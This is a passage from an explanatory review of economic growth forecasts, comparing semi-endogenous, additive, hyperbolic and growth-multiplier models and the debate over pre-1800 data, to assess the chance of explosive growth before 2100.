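Charles Jones is more cautious, suggesting in slides on AI and growth that the great inventions may be what kept growth from slowing. Jones (2025) calls this the Red Queen theory, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In preliminary work that supports the theory, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that past productivity growth came mainly from better machines, whose productivity at a given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. Growth therefore depended on automating more and more tasks. On this reading, 2% growth will continue only if people keep making inventions as important as electricity and computers.

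The steady record also counts against some theories of automation. In the simplest ones, automation permanently raises both growth and the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. A speaker at the Hoover Institution (2025) noted that this is hard to reconcile with the twentieth century, when there was plenty of automation but growth and income shares were stable. Charles Jones still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would speed up growth, so he doesn't treat the record as decisive.

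### How constant growth has been

Growth was certainly slower before the nineteenth century. Benjamin Jones cites an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that starts from the minimum income people need to avoid starvation. US income per person is now about 100 times that minimum. At 2% a year, income takes about 233 years to grow 100-fold, so if growth had always been 2%, Americans would have been on the edge of starvation in the late 1780s, and their grandparents could not have survived. The steady period therefore began with an acceleration, and Davidson finds that income per person in the United States, England and France has grown super-exponentially over the longer run. Growth in the richest economies would look much less constant in a series that started in 1700.

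Growth has varied since 1870 too. In the figures from Müller and colleagues, US growth per person rose until 1990 and then fell back almost to its early twentieth-century rate. Growth in output per hour of work also slowed, from 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007 to 1.6% since, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, favors a long-wave explanation, in which growth rises as a major technology spreads and falls once businesses have exhausted its uses. If that is right, another major technology could reverse the slowdown.

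This variation never brings growth close to 30%, but it matters because a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish can average 2% without anything holding growth at that rate.

### Why growth may depend on the number of researchers

In 1995, Charles Jones drew attention to a puzzle in the record. Research effort had increased greatly, but productivity growth had not. Davidson describes the same pattern over the last 80 years, with exponential growth in the number of researchers and merely constant growth in output per person. Jones's explanation is now called the semi-endogenous growth model, and it starts from an equation for the output of research:

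dA/dt = δ × A^φ × L^λ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas, and if it is lower, some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas.

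Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ × A^(φ−1) × L^λ

For g to stay constant, the right-hand side must stay constant. If L grows at a rate n, then L^λ grows at λn, while A^(φ−1) changes at (φ − 1) × g. The two must cancel, so

g = λn ÷ (1 − φ)

provided φ is below 1. Steady growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and a larger number that has stopped growing cannot sustain it. In the simplest version, which leaves out capital, income per person grows at the same rate as technology.

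Suppose λ = 1 and φ = 0, so that each researcher adds the same amount to technology however much people already know. If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, income per person also grows by 2%. Now let n halve to 1%, or fall to zero. The formula gives long-run growth of 1% or zero, but it takes a long time to get there:

| Growth in researchers after the change | Income growth after 20 years | After 40 years | After 80 years | Long run |
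|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

The delay depends on φ. With φ = −1, the number of researchers would have to grow by 4% a year to sustain 2% income growth, and if n halved, the adjustment would be twice as fast.

It is reasonable to expect a slowdown in n. In Jones's (2024) summary of the theory in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, income per person depends on ideas, and ideas depend on people. The United Nations expects population growth to slow. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population while a rising share of people go into research, but that share cannot rise forever. So the theory, which was designed to explain constant growth in the past, predicts slower growth in the future unless something such as AI greatly increases the supply of researchers.

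The main weakness is the evidence on φ. Economists know little about research effort before the Second World War, and formal research spending covers only part of the work that leads to new ideas. Estimates also depend on how progress is measured. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, takes 18 times as much research effort as in the 1970s, and concluded that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. Alexey Guzey and colleagues replied that this assumes progress should be measured in percentages. Measured by transistors added per researcher each year, productivity has risen a lot.

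### Whether productivity growth is additive

The economist Thomas Philippon takes this point much further in *Additive Growth* (2022), arguing that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has gained about 0.0245 every year since. Annual growth therefore falls from 2.45% at the start to half that after about 40 years and 1% after 60. He concludes that productivity only seems to have slowed because it is compared with the wrong benchmark, constant percentage growth.

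To test this, he imagines two forecasters in 1983 who have data only from 1947 onwards. One assumes productivity grows by a constant percentage each year (the exponential model), and the other assumes it grows by a constant amount (the additive model). The two models fit the data up to 1983 about equally well, but from 1984 to 2019 actual productivity stays close to the additive forecast and falls far below the exponential one. Across 23 countries since 1890, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. Even Taiwan's productivity, which rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, followed a nearly straight line.

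Income per person still rises by a larger amount each year in this model, because people invest in more capital as productivity improves, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Philippon projects that, with a constant population, US output in 2060 would be 1.59 times its 2020 level, compared with about 2 times if productivity kept growing by 1.2% a year. Extending his arithmetic to 2100 gives about 3.9 times the 2020 level with constant productivity growth and 2.2 times in the additive model, where output per person would by then be growing by roughly 0.75% a year.

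*Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares the exponential and additive models more formally. It starts with a 90% prior weight on the exponential model, lets the trend in each model drift over time, and updates the weights according to how well each model predicts productivity ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 hardly move the weights, but since about 1980 nearly all the weight has been on the additive model, apart from a dip in the 2000s. The result also holds when growth is made to return to a long-run average, as in the forecasting models for world income. Professional forecasters' predictions also fit the additive model better, though people who had watched growth slow for decades might well predict a further slowdown whatever model they used.

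A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that the additive model's better fit reflects assumptions about errors more than the shape of growth. The objection has some merit. Productivity growth was about three times as volatile before the Second World War as after it, which doesn't fit well with a model whose errors are a constant percentage of productivity, and the formal comparison depends partly on whether a model gets the size of its errors right. But Callum Jones and colleagues also compared the models' central forecasts alone, and the additive model still did better.

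The comparison has other limits. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reject models whose growth curves upwards more weakly than an exponential, and they found the evidence for China ambiguous. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they describe US growth as "conditionally additive", which allows the size of the increments to change. Around 1930, the yearly gain rose to about three and a half times its earlier size. Philippon finds earlier breaks in British data, between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830, and links them to major new technologies.

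These breaks matter for a forecast to 2100 because another could occur. If one as large as that of the 1930s had occurred in 2020, then by Philippon's figures, growth in output per hour would have risen from about 1.3% to about 4.5% a year once capital had caught up, and then gradually declined. That would be a remarkable change, but still far below 30%.

The semi-endogenous model gives Philippon's result, exactly additive growth, when φ = 0 and the number of researchers is constant. Callum Jones and colleagues conclude that φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole, but the number of researchers has not been constant. If it grew while the yearly increments stayed the same, either the extra researchers added very little or φ is negative, meaning that ideas became harder to find. Philippon acknowledges that a growing population could disrupt additive growth, and replies that all growth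 models face this problem.

### Whether any model keeps growth constant

The semi-endogenous and additive accounts predict that percentage growth will decline. For decades, economists have looked for a theory in which growth stays constant without any special assumption. Davidson says they have found this "strikingly difficult" because their models usually give constant growth only if some parameter takes one exact value, which he calls a knife-edge condition.

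If the number of researchers is constant, the research equation gives constant growth only when φ is exactly 1. If φ is slightly higher, growth accelerates until technology becomes infinite, and if φ is slightly lower, growth falls towards zero. As with Roodman's curve, this is easy to calculate from the reciprocal of the growth rate, which changes by 1 − φ each year. At 2% growth, the reciprocal is 50. If φ = 1.1, it falls by 0.1 a year and reaches zero after 500 years, when technology becomes infinite. If φ = 0.9, it rises by 0.1 a year, and growth is down to 1% after 500 years. There is no obvious reason for φ to be exactly 1. If it were, growth would also have accelerated as the number of researchers increased, but growth did not accelerate.

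Davidson cites a 2007 proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models needs some knife-edge condition of this kind. Such a condition can still be plausible if some mechanism holds the parameter in place. The semi-endogenous model also has a knife-edge condition, but it applies to population growth, which must be constant, rather than to ideas. That assumption was roughly right for the twentieth century but is unlikely to be right for this one.

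The argument is stronger over very long periods than over the eight decades to 2100. Starting from 2% with a constant number of researchers, φ = 1.1 gives growth of 2.4% after 80 years, and φ = 0.9 gives 1.7%. Either would be hard to distinguish from constant growth. A φ of 1.5 would give 10%, and a φ of zero would give 0.8%. So φ would not have to be exactly 1 for growth to stay near 2% until 2100, but it would have to be fairly close, and Callum Jones and colleagues put it near zero.

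Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020) models constant growth without assuming a convenient parameter value. In his model, returns to research increase, which would normally make growth accelerate. But profits attract new firms, which spread the research effort more thinly, and these firms enter at exactly the rate that keeps growth constant.

Davidson doubts two implications of Peretto's model. The first is that the number of firms grows faster than the population, whereas in many industries a few large firms have become more dominant. The second is that output would become infinite in a finite time if a government banned new firms, which would mean that people who start firms do enormous damage to long-run prosperity. Because of Peretto's work, Davidson still thinks some balancing pressure may exist, even if the model is wrong about how it works, and he now puts slightly more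 weight on growth staying exponential.

After reviewing these theories, Davidson thinks there is about a 75% probability that semi-endogenous models explain the recent steady growth. He found none of the models that predict exponential growth for the rest of this century convincing. Because constant growth is hard to explain, he also became more inclined to see the last 150 years as transitional. They could be a shift from accelerating growth in the past to slowing growth in the future, or a temporary break in a longer acceleration.

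Davidson's assessment implies that a forecaster who extends 2% growth to 2100 as her central estimate has no convincing theory of why the trend should last. If the alternative to a lasting trend is the slowdown that semi-endogenous models predict without advanced AI, her probability of explosive growth should hardly change. If the alternative is that steady growth is a pause in a longer acceleration, her probability could rise a great deal. She can't tell which alternative is right from the growth record of the richest economies alone.

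## Which modelling choices make the probabilities so far apart?

Roodman's model gives a chance of more than 90% that growth reaches 30% before 2100, while the statistical models fitted to data since 1900 give practically none. The forecasts start from different dates, and some measure world output while others measure output per person. Only some contain a parameter that lets growth accelerate. The forecasts also differ in how they use the current growth rate and how much weight they give old data. Changing one choice at a time shows how much each one matters.

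### The starting date

Davidson refitted Roodman's model several times, dropping more of the early data each time but keeping the equation the same. The table shows the year by which each version gives a 50% chance of 30% growth.

| First observation | Median year of 30% growth |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 |
| 2000 BCE | 2046 |
| 1 CE | 2051 |
| 1000 | 2091 |
| 1300 | 2098 |
| 1600 | 2171 |
| 1800 | 2213 |

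The projected date changes little as long as the series includes the first millennium, when growth was very slow. Without those centuries the date is 40 years later, and with a series that starts in 1600 it is well after 2100.

The last three dates are unreliable. Davidson found the constants hard to estimate from so few observations, and the fitted values imply that the economy loses 8% to 17% of its value every year, compared with 0.003% in the full series. When he stopped the search for the best values early, the median dates were several decades sooner. The version that starts in 1800 also has a B of only 0.03. With that B, growth would take about 1,000 years to rise from 3% to 30% on the simple curve without losses or shocks, so the date of 2213 depends heavily on the other constants.

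The same kind of flexible model predicts explosive growth within decades when fitted to data since 10,000 BCE, and a plateau when fitted to data since 1950. Davidson notes that models of this kind, fitted to GWP since 1950, typically imply that growth slows as output rises and that output eventually levels off. World growth was nearly 5% a year in the 1950s and has been lower in recent decades, while the economy has become many times larger, so a model that relates growth to the size of the economy will find that size slows growth.

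Davidson also checked whether the industrial revolution alone produces the acceleration. Data from 10,000 BCE to 1600 give a B of 0.18 and a median date of 2951, and data since 1800 give a B of 0.03. Both estimates of B are positive but far below the 0.55 from the whole series, which suggests that much of the 0.55 comes from the rise in growth between the two periods. However, the early estimate is sensitive to the start date. When he started the pre-1600 series in 5000 BCE, B rose to 0.50 and the median date became 2305.

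The last observation and the form of the curve can matter as much as the first observation. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a simple hyperbola to world output from 1 to 1973 CE. Although the curve accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the data, it reaches infinity in 1987, only 14 years after the last observation. A simple hyperbola fixes B at 1. The paper concludes that a quadratic hyperbola, which corresponds to a B of 0.5, should describe output better. That value is close to Roodman's estimate.

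### A parameter for acceleration

The models that forecasters usually fit to data since 1900 have no equivalent of B. Adding one would stop them from ruling out acceleration in advance, but wouldn't necessarily raise the probability of explosive growth this century by much.

For growth to rise from 3% to 30%, the reciprocal of the growth rate has to fall from 33.3 to 3.3. It falls by B every year, so getting there in the 80 years from 2020 to 2100 requires a B of at least 0.375. With a B of 0.05, it would take 600 years. A forecaster who allows for slight acceleration therefore predicts explosive growth eventually, but usually not before 2100.

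To get a high probability of explosive growth before 2100, a forecaster needs a model with a parameter for acceleration and data that give that parameter a fairly large value. So far, only data from well before 1900 have done that.

### World output or output per person

Roodman fitted his model to three other series starting in 10,000 BCE: world population, world output per person, and output per person in France. He used France to represent the frontier because its records go back a long way.

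The fitted B is about the same for population as for output, but the median date of infinity moves from 2047 to 2175, with a standard error of about 48 years. He suggests that the date is later because the unexpected fall in birth rates forces the model to allow for larger random shocks.

For output per person, the estimates of B are higher, at 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France. If the world estimate is right, the growth rate doubles whenever income per person rises by half. But the model fits both series badly, because income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose suddenly. A smooth curve steep enough to match the rise should have taken off much earlier. In the median simulation for either series, income becomes infinite by 6600 BCE.

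Total output also suits this model better in theory, because the model's equation describes an economy that invests part of its output to produce more output. Output per person is a ratio, and people don't invest a ratio to produce more of it. A poor fit to income per person is therefore some evidence against modelling income per person with one variable, but not much evidence about whether world output accelerates.

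The choice between world output and frontier output per person matters most for recent history, because world growth kept rising until about 1960, after frontier growth had levelled off. Davidson found that French growth was slower than Roodman's model predicts at every observation after 1870. The choice also determines the current growth rate used in forecasts, which is about 3% for world output and 2% for frontier output per person.

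### Starting from the growth rate we actually have

Roodman's equation predicts growth of about 7% at the 2019 level of output, more than twice the actual rate, because it calculates growth from the size of the economy. It uses the current growth rate only as one more observation for estimating its constants.

To start from actual growth, a forecaster can keep B at 0.55 and reduce s until the equation gives today's rate. The time until 30% growth is then (1/g − 1/0.30) ÷ 0.55, where g is the starting rate:

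| Growth at the start | Years until 30% | Date, counting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (the model's own figure) | 20 | 2039 |
| 3.5% | 46 | 2065 |
| 3% | 55 | 2074 |
| 2% | 85 | 2104 |

The delay is so long because the early doublings of the growth rate take the longest. Starting from 3%, growth takes 30 years to reach 6%, another 15 to reach 12% and about eight more to reach 24%. A forecast that starts at 7% skips the slowest part of the acceleration. Output also has to grow about 66-fold for growth to rise from 3% to 30%, compared with 14-fold from a start at 7%.

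This calculation treats the recent shortfall as permanent, whereas Roodman's model treats it as a random fluctuation that has already ended. They therefore differ on how long departures from the curve last. Statisticians use the term serial correlation when a departure in one period makes a similar departure in the next more likely, as in the long runs above and below the curve since 1800.

Davidson thinks the dates from Roodman's model are too early and their range too narrow because the model ignores serial correlation. He mentions several possible causes of the slowdown since the 1960s that could persist, including falling birth rates, a shift of spending towards services and new ideas becoming harder to find.

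When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 2000, the median predicted date of infinite output was 2031. Extending the data to 2019 moved that date 16 years later, to 2047. We would expect this delay if the model keeps forecasting that growth will return to the curve and growth doesn't.

The low-frequency models described earlier let a departure from average growth last for decades but don't let the average rise, whereas Roodman's model lets growth rise over the long run but doesn't let departures last.

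Davidson suggests combining the two features by making the random departure in each period equal to a fraction ε of the previous one plus a new shock. If ε is 0, the departures are independent, as in Roodman's model, and if it is 1, they never fade. He considers values in between more realistic, but he didn't build such a model.

As a rough calculation, suppose growth starts at 3% when the rate on the curve is 7%, and the gap between them, measured in logarithms, halves every 25 years. Growth then reaches 30% after about 36 years, roughly midway between the 20 and 55 years of the two extreme cases. The 25-year figure is only an illustration, and the historical series contains too few long runs to estimate it precisely.

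### Davidson's growth multiplier model

The model that Davidson did build assumes that departures don't fade at all. He calls it the growth multiplier model. It keeps the central idea of Roodman's equation, that growth changes by some factor each time output rises by a given proportion, but it takes that factor from history instead of estimating a curve. It works as follows:

1. Divide the history of GWP into periods in which output grew 1.6-fold, working back from 2019. Early periods last for centuries or longer and recent ones for little more than a decade.
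2. Calculate the average growth rate in each period.
3. Divide each period's growth rate by that of the period before. The result is a growth multiplier. If growth rose from 2% to 3%, for example, the multiplier is 1.5.
4. Draw one of these historical multipliers at random, with recent ones more likely to come up, and multiply the latest growth rate by it. This gives the growth rate for the next period.
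5. Work out how long output takes to grow 1.6-fold at that rate, and repeat from step 4.

If growth in the latest period was 3.5% and the first draw is 1.3, growth in the next period is 3.5% × 1.3 = 4.55%, and output takes ln 1.6 ÷ ln 1.0455, or about 10.6 years, to grow 1.6-fold. If the next draw is 0.8, growth falls to 3.64% and the following period lasts about 13 years. By about 2043, the economy in this simulation is 2.56 times its 2019 size, and growth is barely above its starting rate. Another simulation with higher draws might be approaching 30% growth by then. Running many simulations gives a probability for each date.

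The procedure does not require growth to accelerate. If most of the historical multipliers were below 1, simulated growth would tend to slow. Historically, however, the growth rate has increased by about 40% on average each time output has doubled.

In the growth multiplier model, each growth rate is a multiple of the last, so a slow period reduces growth in every later period. The model also adds each multiplier it draws to the list for future draws, so slow growth in a simulated run makes further slow growth more likely. Davidson suspects that this second choice is controversial and defends it with an extreme case. Roodman's model gives a tiny probability to output staying roughly constant for the next million years. If that happened, his model would still predict a rapid return to growth, because it would not update on the million years.

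With his preferred settings, Davidson gets a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200, and a 15% chance that it never happens. If the model draws only from actual history, the chance that it never happens falls to zero. The 70% date then moves from 2200 to 2147, but the median moves only three years earlier, to 2090. So the rule about adding draws to the list mainly affects the chance of a very long delay.

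The growth multiplier model's median is 50 years later than Roodman's median of 2043, mostly because the model starts from current growth and lets departures from the trend persist. With no extra weight on recent data, its median is 2084, 41 years later than Roodman's. Giving recent data more weight adds only about another decade.

The model is also less sensitive to the starting date. The median explosion date stays between 2082 and 2093 for any start from 10,000 BCE to 1300, but it is 2117 for data starting in 1600 and 2302 for data starting in 1800. Even the shortest series gives at least a 10% chance of an explosion by 2059.

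### How much old data should count

Roodman reduced the weight of ancient observations because they are uncertain. Davidson adds that ancient growth may have little relevance to growth this century, even if the figures are right. In his model, a discount of 0.9 multiplies an observation's weight by 0.9 for each halving of GWP going back in time.

The table shows the weights at different discounts, relative to an observation from 2000, and the resulting medians for periods of 1.6-fold and twofold growth.

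| Discount | Weight of 1940 | Weight of 1820 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Median, 1.6-fold periods | Median, twofold periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2084 | 2071 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 74% | 49% | 2088 | 2072 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 23% | 2093 | 2075 |
| 0.85 | 61% | 38% | 10% | 2105 | 2081 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 4% | 2130 | 2090 |
| 0.7 | 34% | 12% | 0.7% | 2274 | 2105 |

(The weights in the last row follow from the definition of the discount. Davidson's own table prints smaller ones there, which correspond to a discount of 0.6.)

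With Davidson's preferred periods of 1.6-fold growth, a discount of 0.9 delays the median by about 10 years, 0.8 by about 46 and 0.7 by about 190. He considers discounts of 0.8 and below unreasonable because they give overwhelming importance to the last 50 years in a forecast that reaches much further ahead. That is a judgment about how relevant older data are, and someone who believes growth has worked differently since the late nineteenth century could defend a much steeper discount.

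The 190-year delay is not very robust, though. With twofold periods, the same discount delays the median by only 34 years. Davidson thinks this is because shorter periods pick up the slowdown after 2010, which a twofold period averages with the faster growth of the 2000s. A steep discount then makes the model draw that one slowdown repeatedly.

The forecast is even less stable when each period covers less than 1.6-fold growth. With 1.3-fold periods and a discount of 0.7, the median is the year 3756. Davidson doesn't trust results for periods below about 1.5-fold, partly because the old data are too sparse to show changes over such short steps. Short periods also pick up recessions and recoveries, which the model treats as independent changes in long-run growth even though they tend to cancel out.

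Across all the discounts he considers reasonable, the median lies between 2071 and 2105 for the two period lengths in the table. The 10% date moves by less than ten years, but the later percentiles move much more. Growth still accelerates in the long run, even with steep discounts.

Davidson doesn't take the precise dates seriously. He thinks the model overcorrects for slow recent growth, since some return towards the long-run trend is likely, which would make its dates too late. But the model also ignores the demographic transition, the change from about 1880 after which higher output no longer led to more children. If accelerating growth depended on a growing population, past multipliers overstate how much growth will rise, and the dates are too early. The division into periods is also somewhat arbitrary, and he justifies it only by its resemblance to Roodman's equation.

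He therefore offers the model as a reasonable outside view for someone who accepts the basic explanation of accelerating growth. The 50% chance by 2093 doesn't account for the possibility that this explanation is wrong or no longer applies.

### The answers side by side

The table compares the methods on the chance of 30% growth before 2100, but their forecasts are of different quantities. The 2047 date in Roodman's article is the median year of infinite output, so the table instead uses the date when growth first exceeds 30%. The growth multiplier forecast is of sustained growth above 30%. The forecasts based on data since 1900 are of growth in output per person, usually averaged over many decades, and a short explosion near the end of the century would raise that average only modestly. Each probability also assumes that the method's model is right, except in the expert survey, where respondents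 could allow for doubts about any model.

| Method | Record used | Forecast | Chance of 30% growth before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | GWP since 10,000 BCE | First year above 30%: 50% by 2043, 90% by 2065 | Over 90% |
| Same B, starting from 3% growth | GWP since 10,000 BCE and current growth | 30% growth in about 2074, without shocks | No probability |
| Roodman's model, refitted | GWP since 1800 | 50% by 2213, from a poor fit | Under 50% |
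| Growth multiplier model | GWP since 10,000 BCE, with more weight on recent data | Sustained growth above 30%: 10% by 2036, 50% by 2093 | Just over 50% |
| Low-frequency models | Output per person since 1900 | Average of about 2% a year, standard deviation of one point | Practically zero |
| Growth models with steady productivity growth | Mostly data since 1900 | 1–3% a year per person | Excluded by assumption |
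| Expert survey of 2018 | Economists' judgment | Average of 2.06% a year per person to 2100 | Below 10%, and probably below 1%, on Davidson's reading |
| Two percent frontier trend, extended | US output per person since 1870 | About 2% a year | None if the trend holds |

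## Can the data from before 1800 support an accelerating trend?

Growth since 1900 shows little sign of acceleration, so a forecaster who expects explosive growth on historical grounds has to rely on older figures. Nobody measured world output at the time, so economic historians reconstructed it much later. Forecasters disagree about whether these estimates are good enough to show that growth was speeding up before the industrial revolution.

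### How economists estimate ancient output

Researchers estimate output before 1800 by multiplying estimates of population and average income. Income is the easier of the two to estimate. As Roodman explained in his article for Open Philanthropy, most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so output grew mostly because population did. Consistent with this, in comparisons between countries for the years 1 to 1500, places with better land and technology had denser populations but not noticeably richer people.

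The economic historian Brad De Long built a series that goes back to 1 million BCE. According to the economist Robin Hanson, who later modelled the same series, De Long also estimated income from population, using a simple linear relation between the population's growth rate and income per person (Hanson 1998, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*). An error in De Long's population figures therefore affects both the population and the income per person that he multiplied.

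Most of the population figures come from a few compilations that draw on one another. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, traces their sources. Kremer took most of his figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of world population history, adding United Nations data from 1920 onwards and some 1960 estimates by Edward Deevey for dates before 10,000 BCE. Angus Maddison made some estimates of his own in 2001, but he used the atlas to fill gaps and drew heavily on it for everything before 1500. De Long's population figures before 1800 are largely Kremer's. If these series agree about an early century, that is mostly because they share a source.

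McEvedy and Jones admitted that their treatment of the earlier periods was hypothetical, adding that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." They had some real evidence, such as the censuses of ancient China and Rome, but even a census leaves room for disagreement. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a post on the historian's blog Book and Sword, reports that serious estimates of the Roman empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and those for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty.

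Errors much smaller than these would change the apparent trend. In Roodman's data, output grew by 0.04% a year between 1 and 1000 CE, a total increase of about 50%. If the world of 1 CE had 50% more people than the compilers estimated, output did not grow in that millennium, and if it had a third fewer, output grew at twice the rate in the data.

Book and Sword adds that compilers such as McEvedy and Jones tend to assume that population grows exponentially and choose their numbers accordingly. If so, a finding that growth was steady before 1800 may only reproduce their assumption.

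### Garfinkel's case against a long acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

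He also tested what the figures would show if they were accurate. He fitted an equation of the same form as Roodman's to world population, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one observation at a time. The exponent B was not significantly above zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so constant exponential growth fitted well.

When he gave more weight to growth rates that covered longer intervals, B became significantly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when growth was very slow. Without that interval, B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the industrial revolution.

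Garfinkel thinks people have read too much into Kremer's finding that B is about 1 over the whole record. If there had been no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards, a regression would also give a B well above zero, because any lasting rise in growth produces a positive B. To tell a long acceleration from a single jump, a forecaster has to look at the period before the jump.

Archaeology might provide better evidence for that period. Researchers use radiocarbon to date charcoal, bones and other remains, and take more finds from a given century as a sign of a larger population, after correcting for the loss of older material. The graphs that Garfinkel consulted mostly show separate, sudden regional surges, which the archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many regions, population then stayed flat or fell. Over the few thousand years that contained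 each surge, average growth was already about as fast as it was from 1 to 1500 CE, if the usual estimates for that later period are right.

Other archaeological work only partly supports this reading. Stephen Shennan and his colleagues collected more than 13,500 radiocarbon dates for Neolithic Europe and sorted them into 12 regions, many of which went through large swings in population, according to EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*. But Zahid, Robinson and Kelly found the same long-term growth rate among prehistoric populations that lived in different environments and got their food in different ways (*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*). If that is right, farming did not produce a lasting jump in growth either. The evidence from cemeteries is inconclusive because it shows that women had more children once people took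 up farming, but not how many more people died.

Garfinkel read the growth rates off published graphs and did no statistical analysis of the radiocarbon data himself. He put the chance that the data are practically useless for this question at about one in three. He concluded that nobody knows much about growth before the industrial revolution. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around it, and a single transition explains the record at least as well as a long acceleration.

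### Why growth might have jumped

On the step-change view, growth rose in a few jumps and was roughly steady between them. Garfinkel leans towards this view, mainly because of what economic historians have written about the industrial revolution.

The location of the industrial revolution is hard to explain if growth depends on the number of people who can have ideas. A very large share of the key inventions came from Britain. China was about as advanced and had roughly 30 times as many people, yet historians think it made hardly any technological progress in the same period.

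Differences between countries today also show that something other than size can hold growth back. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, although the two countries started out alike in many ways. Garfinkel suggests that barriers of this kind once affected every country. For example, nearly all the energy in a farming economy came from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals, and this limited how much energy each person could use until coal removed the limit.

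He also lists changes in transport, education, finance, law and attitudes to commerce. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a long list makes a jump less likely, because the effects of many separate changes would add up to gradual acceleration unless they all happened at once, which would itself need explaining. Garfinkel replied that the changes may have set one another off. In the historian Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, which together with cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines, and the machines then kept growth going. But Garfinkel conceded that accounts like this are never entirely satisfying.

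The economic historian Anton Howes took a position between these two. Every improvement, such as the tractor, eventually runs out of new places to be used, so its effect on growth fades. Growth looks smooth when improvements follow closely on one another and stagnant when they are far apart. An improvement's effect also depends on the size of its industry. A brilliant advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in total output, because most of the economy was farming. World output could therefore have grown slowly for centuries while inventors were becoming more productive.

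### The replies from Roodman and Christiano

Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel's evidence counts against B = 1, but growth accelerates at any B above zero, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Rejecting B = 1 therefore provides little evidence about whether the historical data support explosive growth.

Garfinkel accepted this criticism. He had started with B = 1 and only partly revised the document to cover smaller values. His regression tested both, however, and its interval for data up to 1700 only narrowly excludes Roodman's 0.55. The interval contains 0.3 and 0.4, either of which would make growth speed up slowly. At B = 0.3, growth would take about 100 years to rise from 3% to 30%. The population figures before 1700 can rule out the fast acceleration that Kremer found, but they cannot distinguish slow acceleration from none.

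Roodman also thought that Garfinkel needed to specify how errors behave. If a model is a curve plus an error term, and nobody says how the errors behave, then every curve fits. Roodman's example was the Manhattan skyline, which would fit world population if the error term could absorb the difference. Statisticians usually assume that each error is independent of the last, so a long run of errors in the same direction is evidence against a model. An S-curve that levelled off in 1950, for example, would have been too low in every later year. Garfinkel made his comparisons by eye, without this check, and he agreed that he had never said what would count as confirmation. Roodman's curve can be checked this way, but it does not pass comfortably, because it has long runs of errors in the same direction since 1800.

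Christiano's argument was about simplicity. A model with several growth modes needs a growth rate for each one and a date for each change, while a single curve needs only a few constants. The extra constants make it easier to fit any record, including one produced by a smooth process with random shocks. But someone who starts out thinking that "several modes" and "one curve" are equally likely must divide the probability of "several modes" among many more combinations of values, so each combination starts out less likely.

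He added that the evidence for separate modes is weak. People take the idea seriously because historians speak of an agricultural and an industrial revolution, and he thought it inconsistent to trust that tradition among historians while dismissing the population figures as guesswork. Separate exponential modes also fit the data after 1500 badly, which are the data Garfinkel trusts most. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like one exponential replacing another. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also increased populations in Europe and China then, which he sees as a one-off event that obscures the underlying trend.

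However, Christiano conceded that the data from 1 to 1500 CE should count neither for nor against a smooth acceleration. He had believed that growth must have been faster after 1 CE than before it. If population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have grown about 13,000-fold by 1 CE, which is far too much. But if the figure for 1 CE is wrong and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a more plausible 100-fold increase, with no need for any acceleration. Christiano thought an error of that size was quite possible.

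Roodman has also conceded that growth quite plausibly accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that the last episode is over. When fitted to data up to 1700, his model implied a probability of only about 0.1 for output as high as that of 1820, so he doubted that the apparent revolutions were just random variation around a single curve. A single one-in-ten outcome is weak evidence by itself, but this one came exactly when the step-change view predicts a break.

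### How much the early acceleration depends on the method

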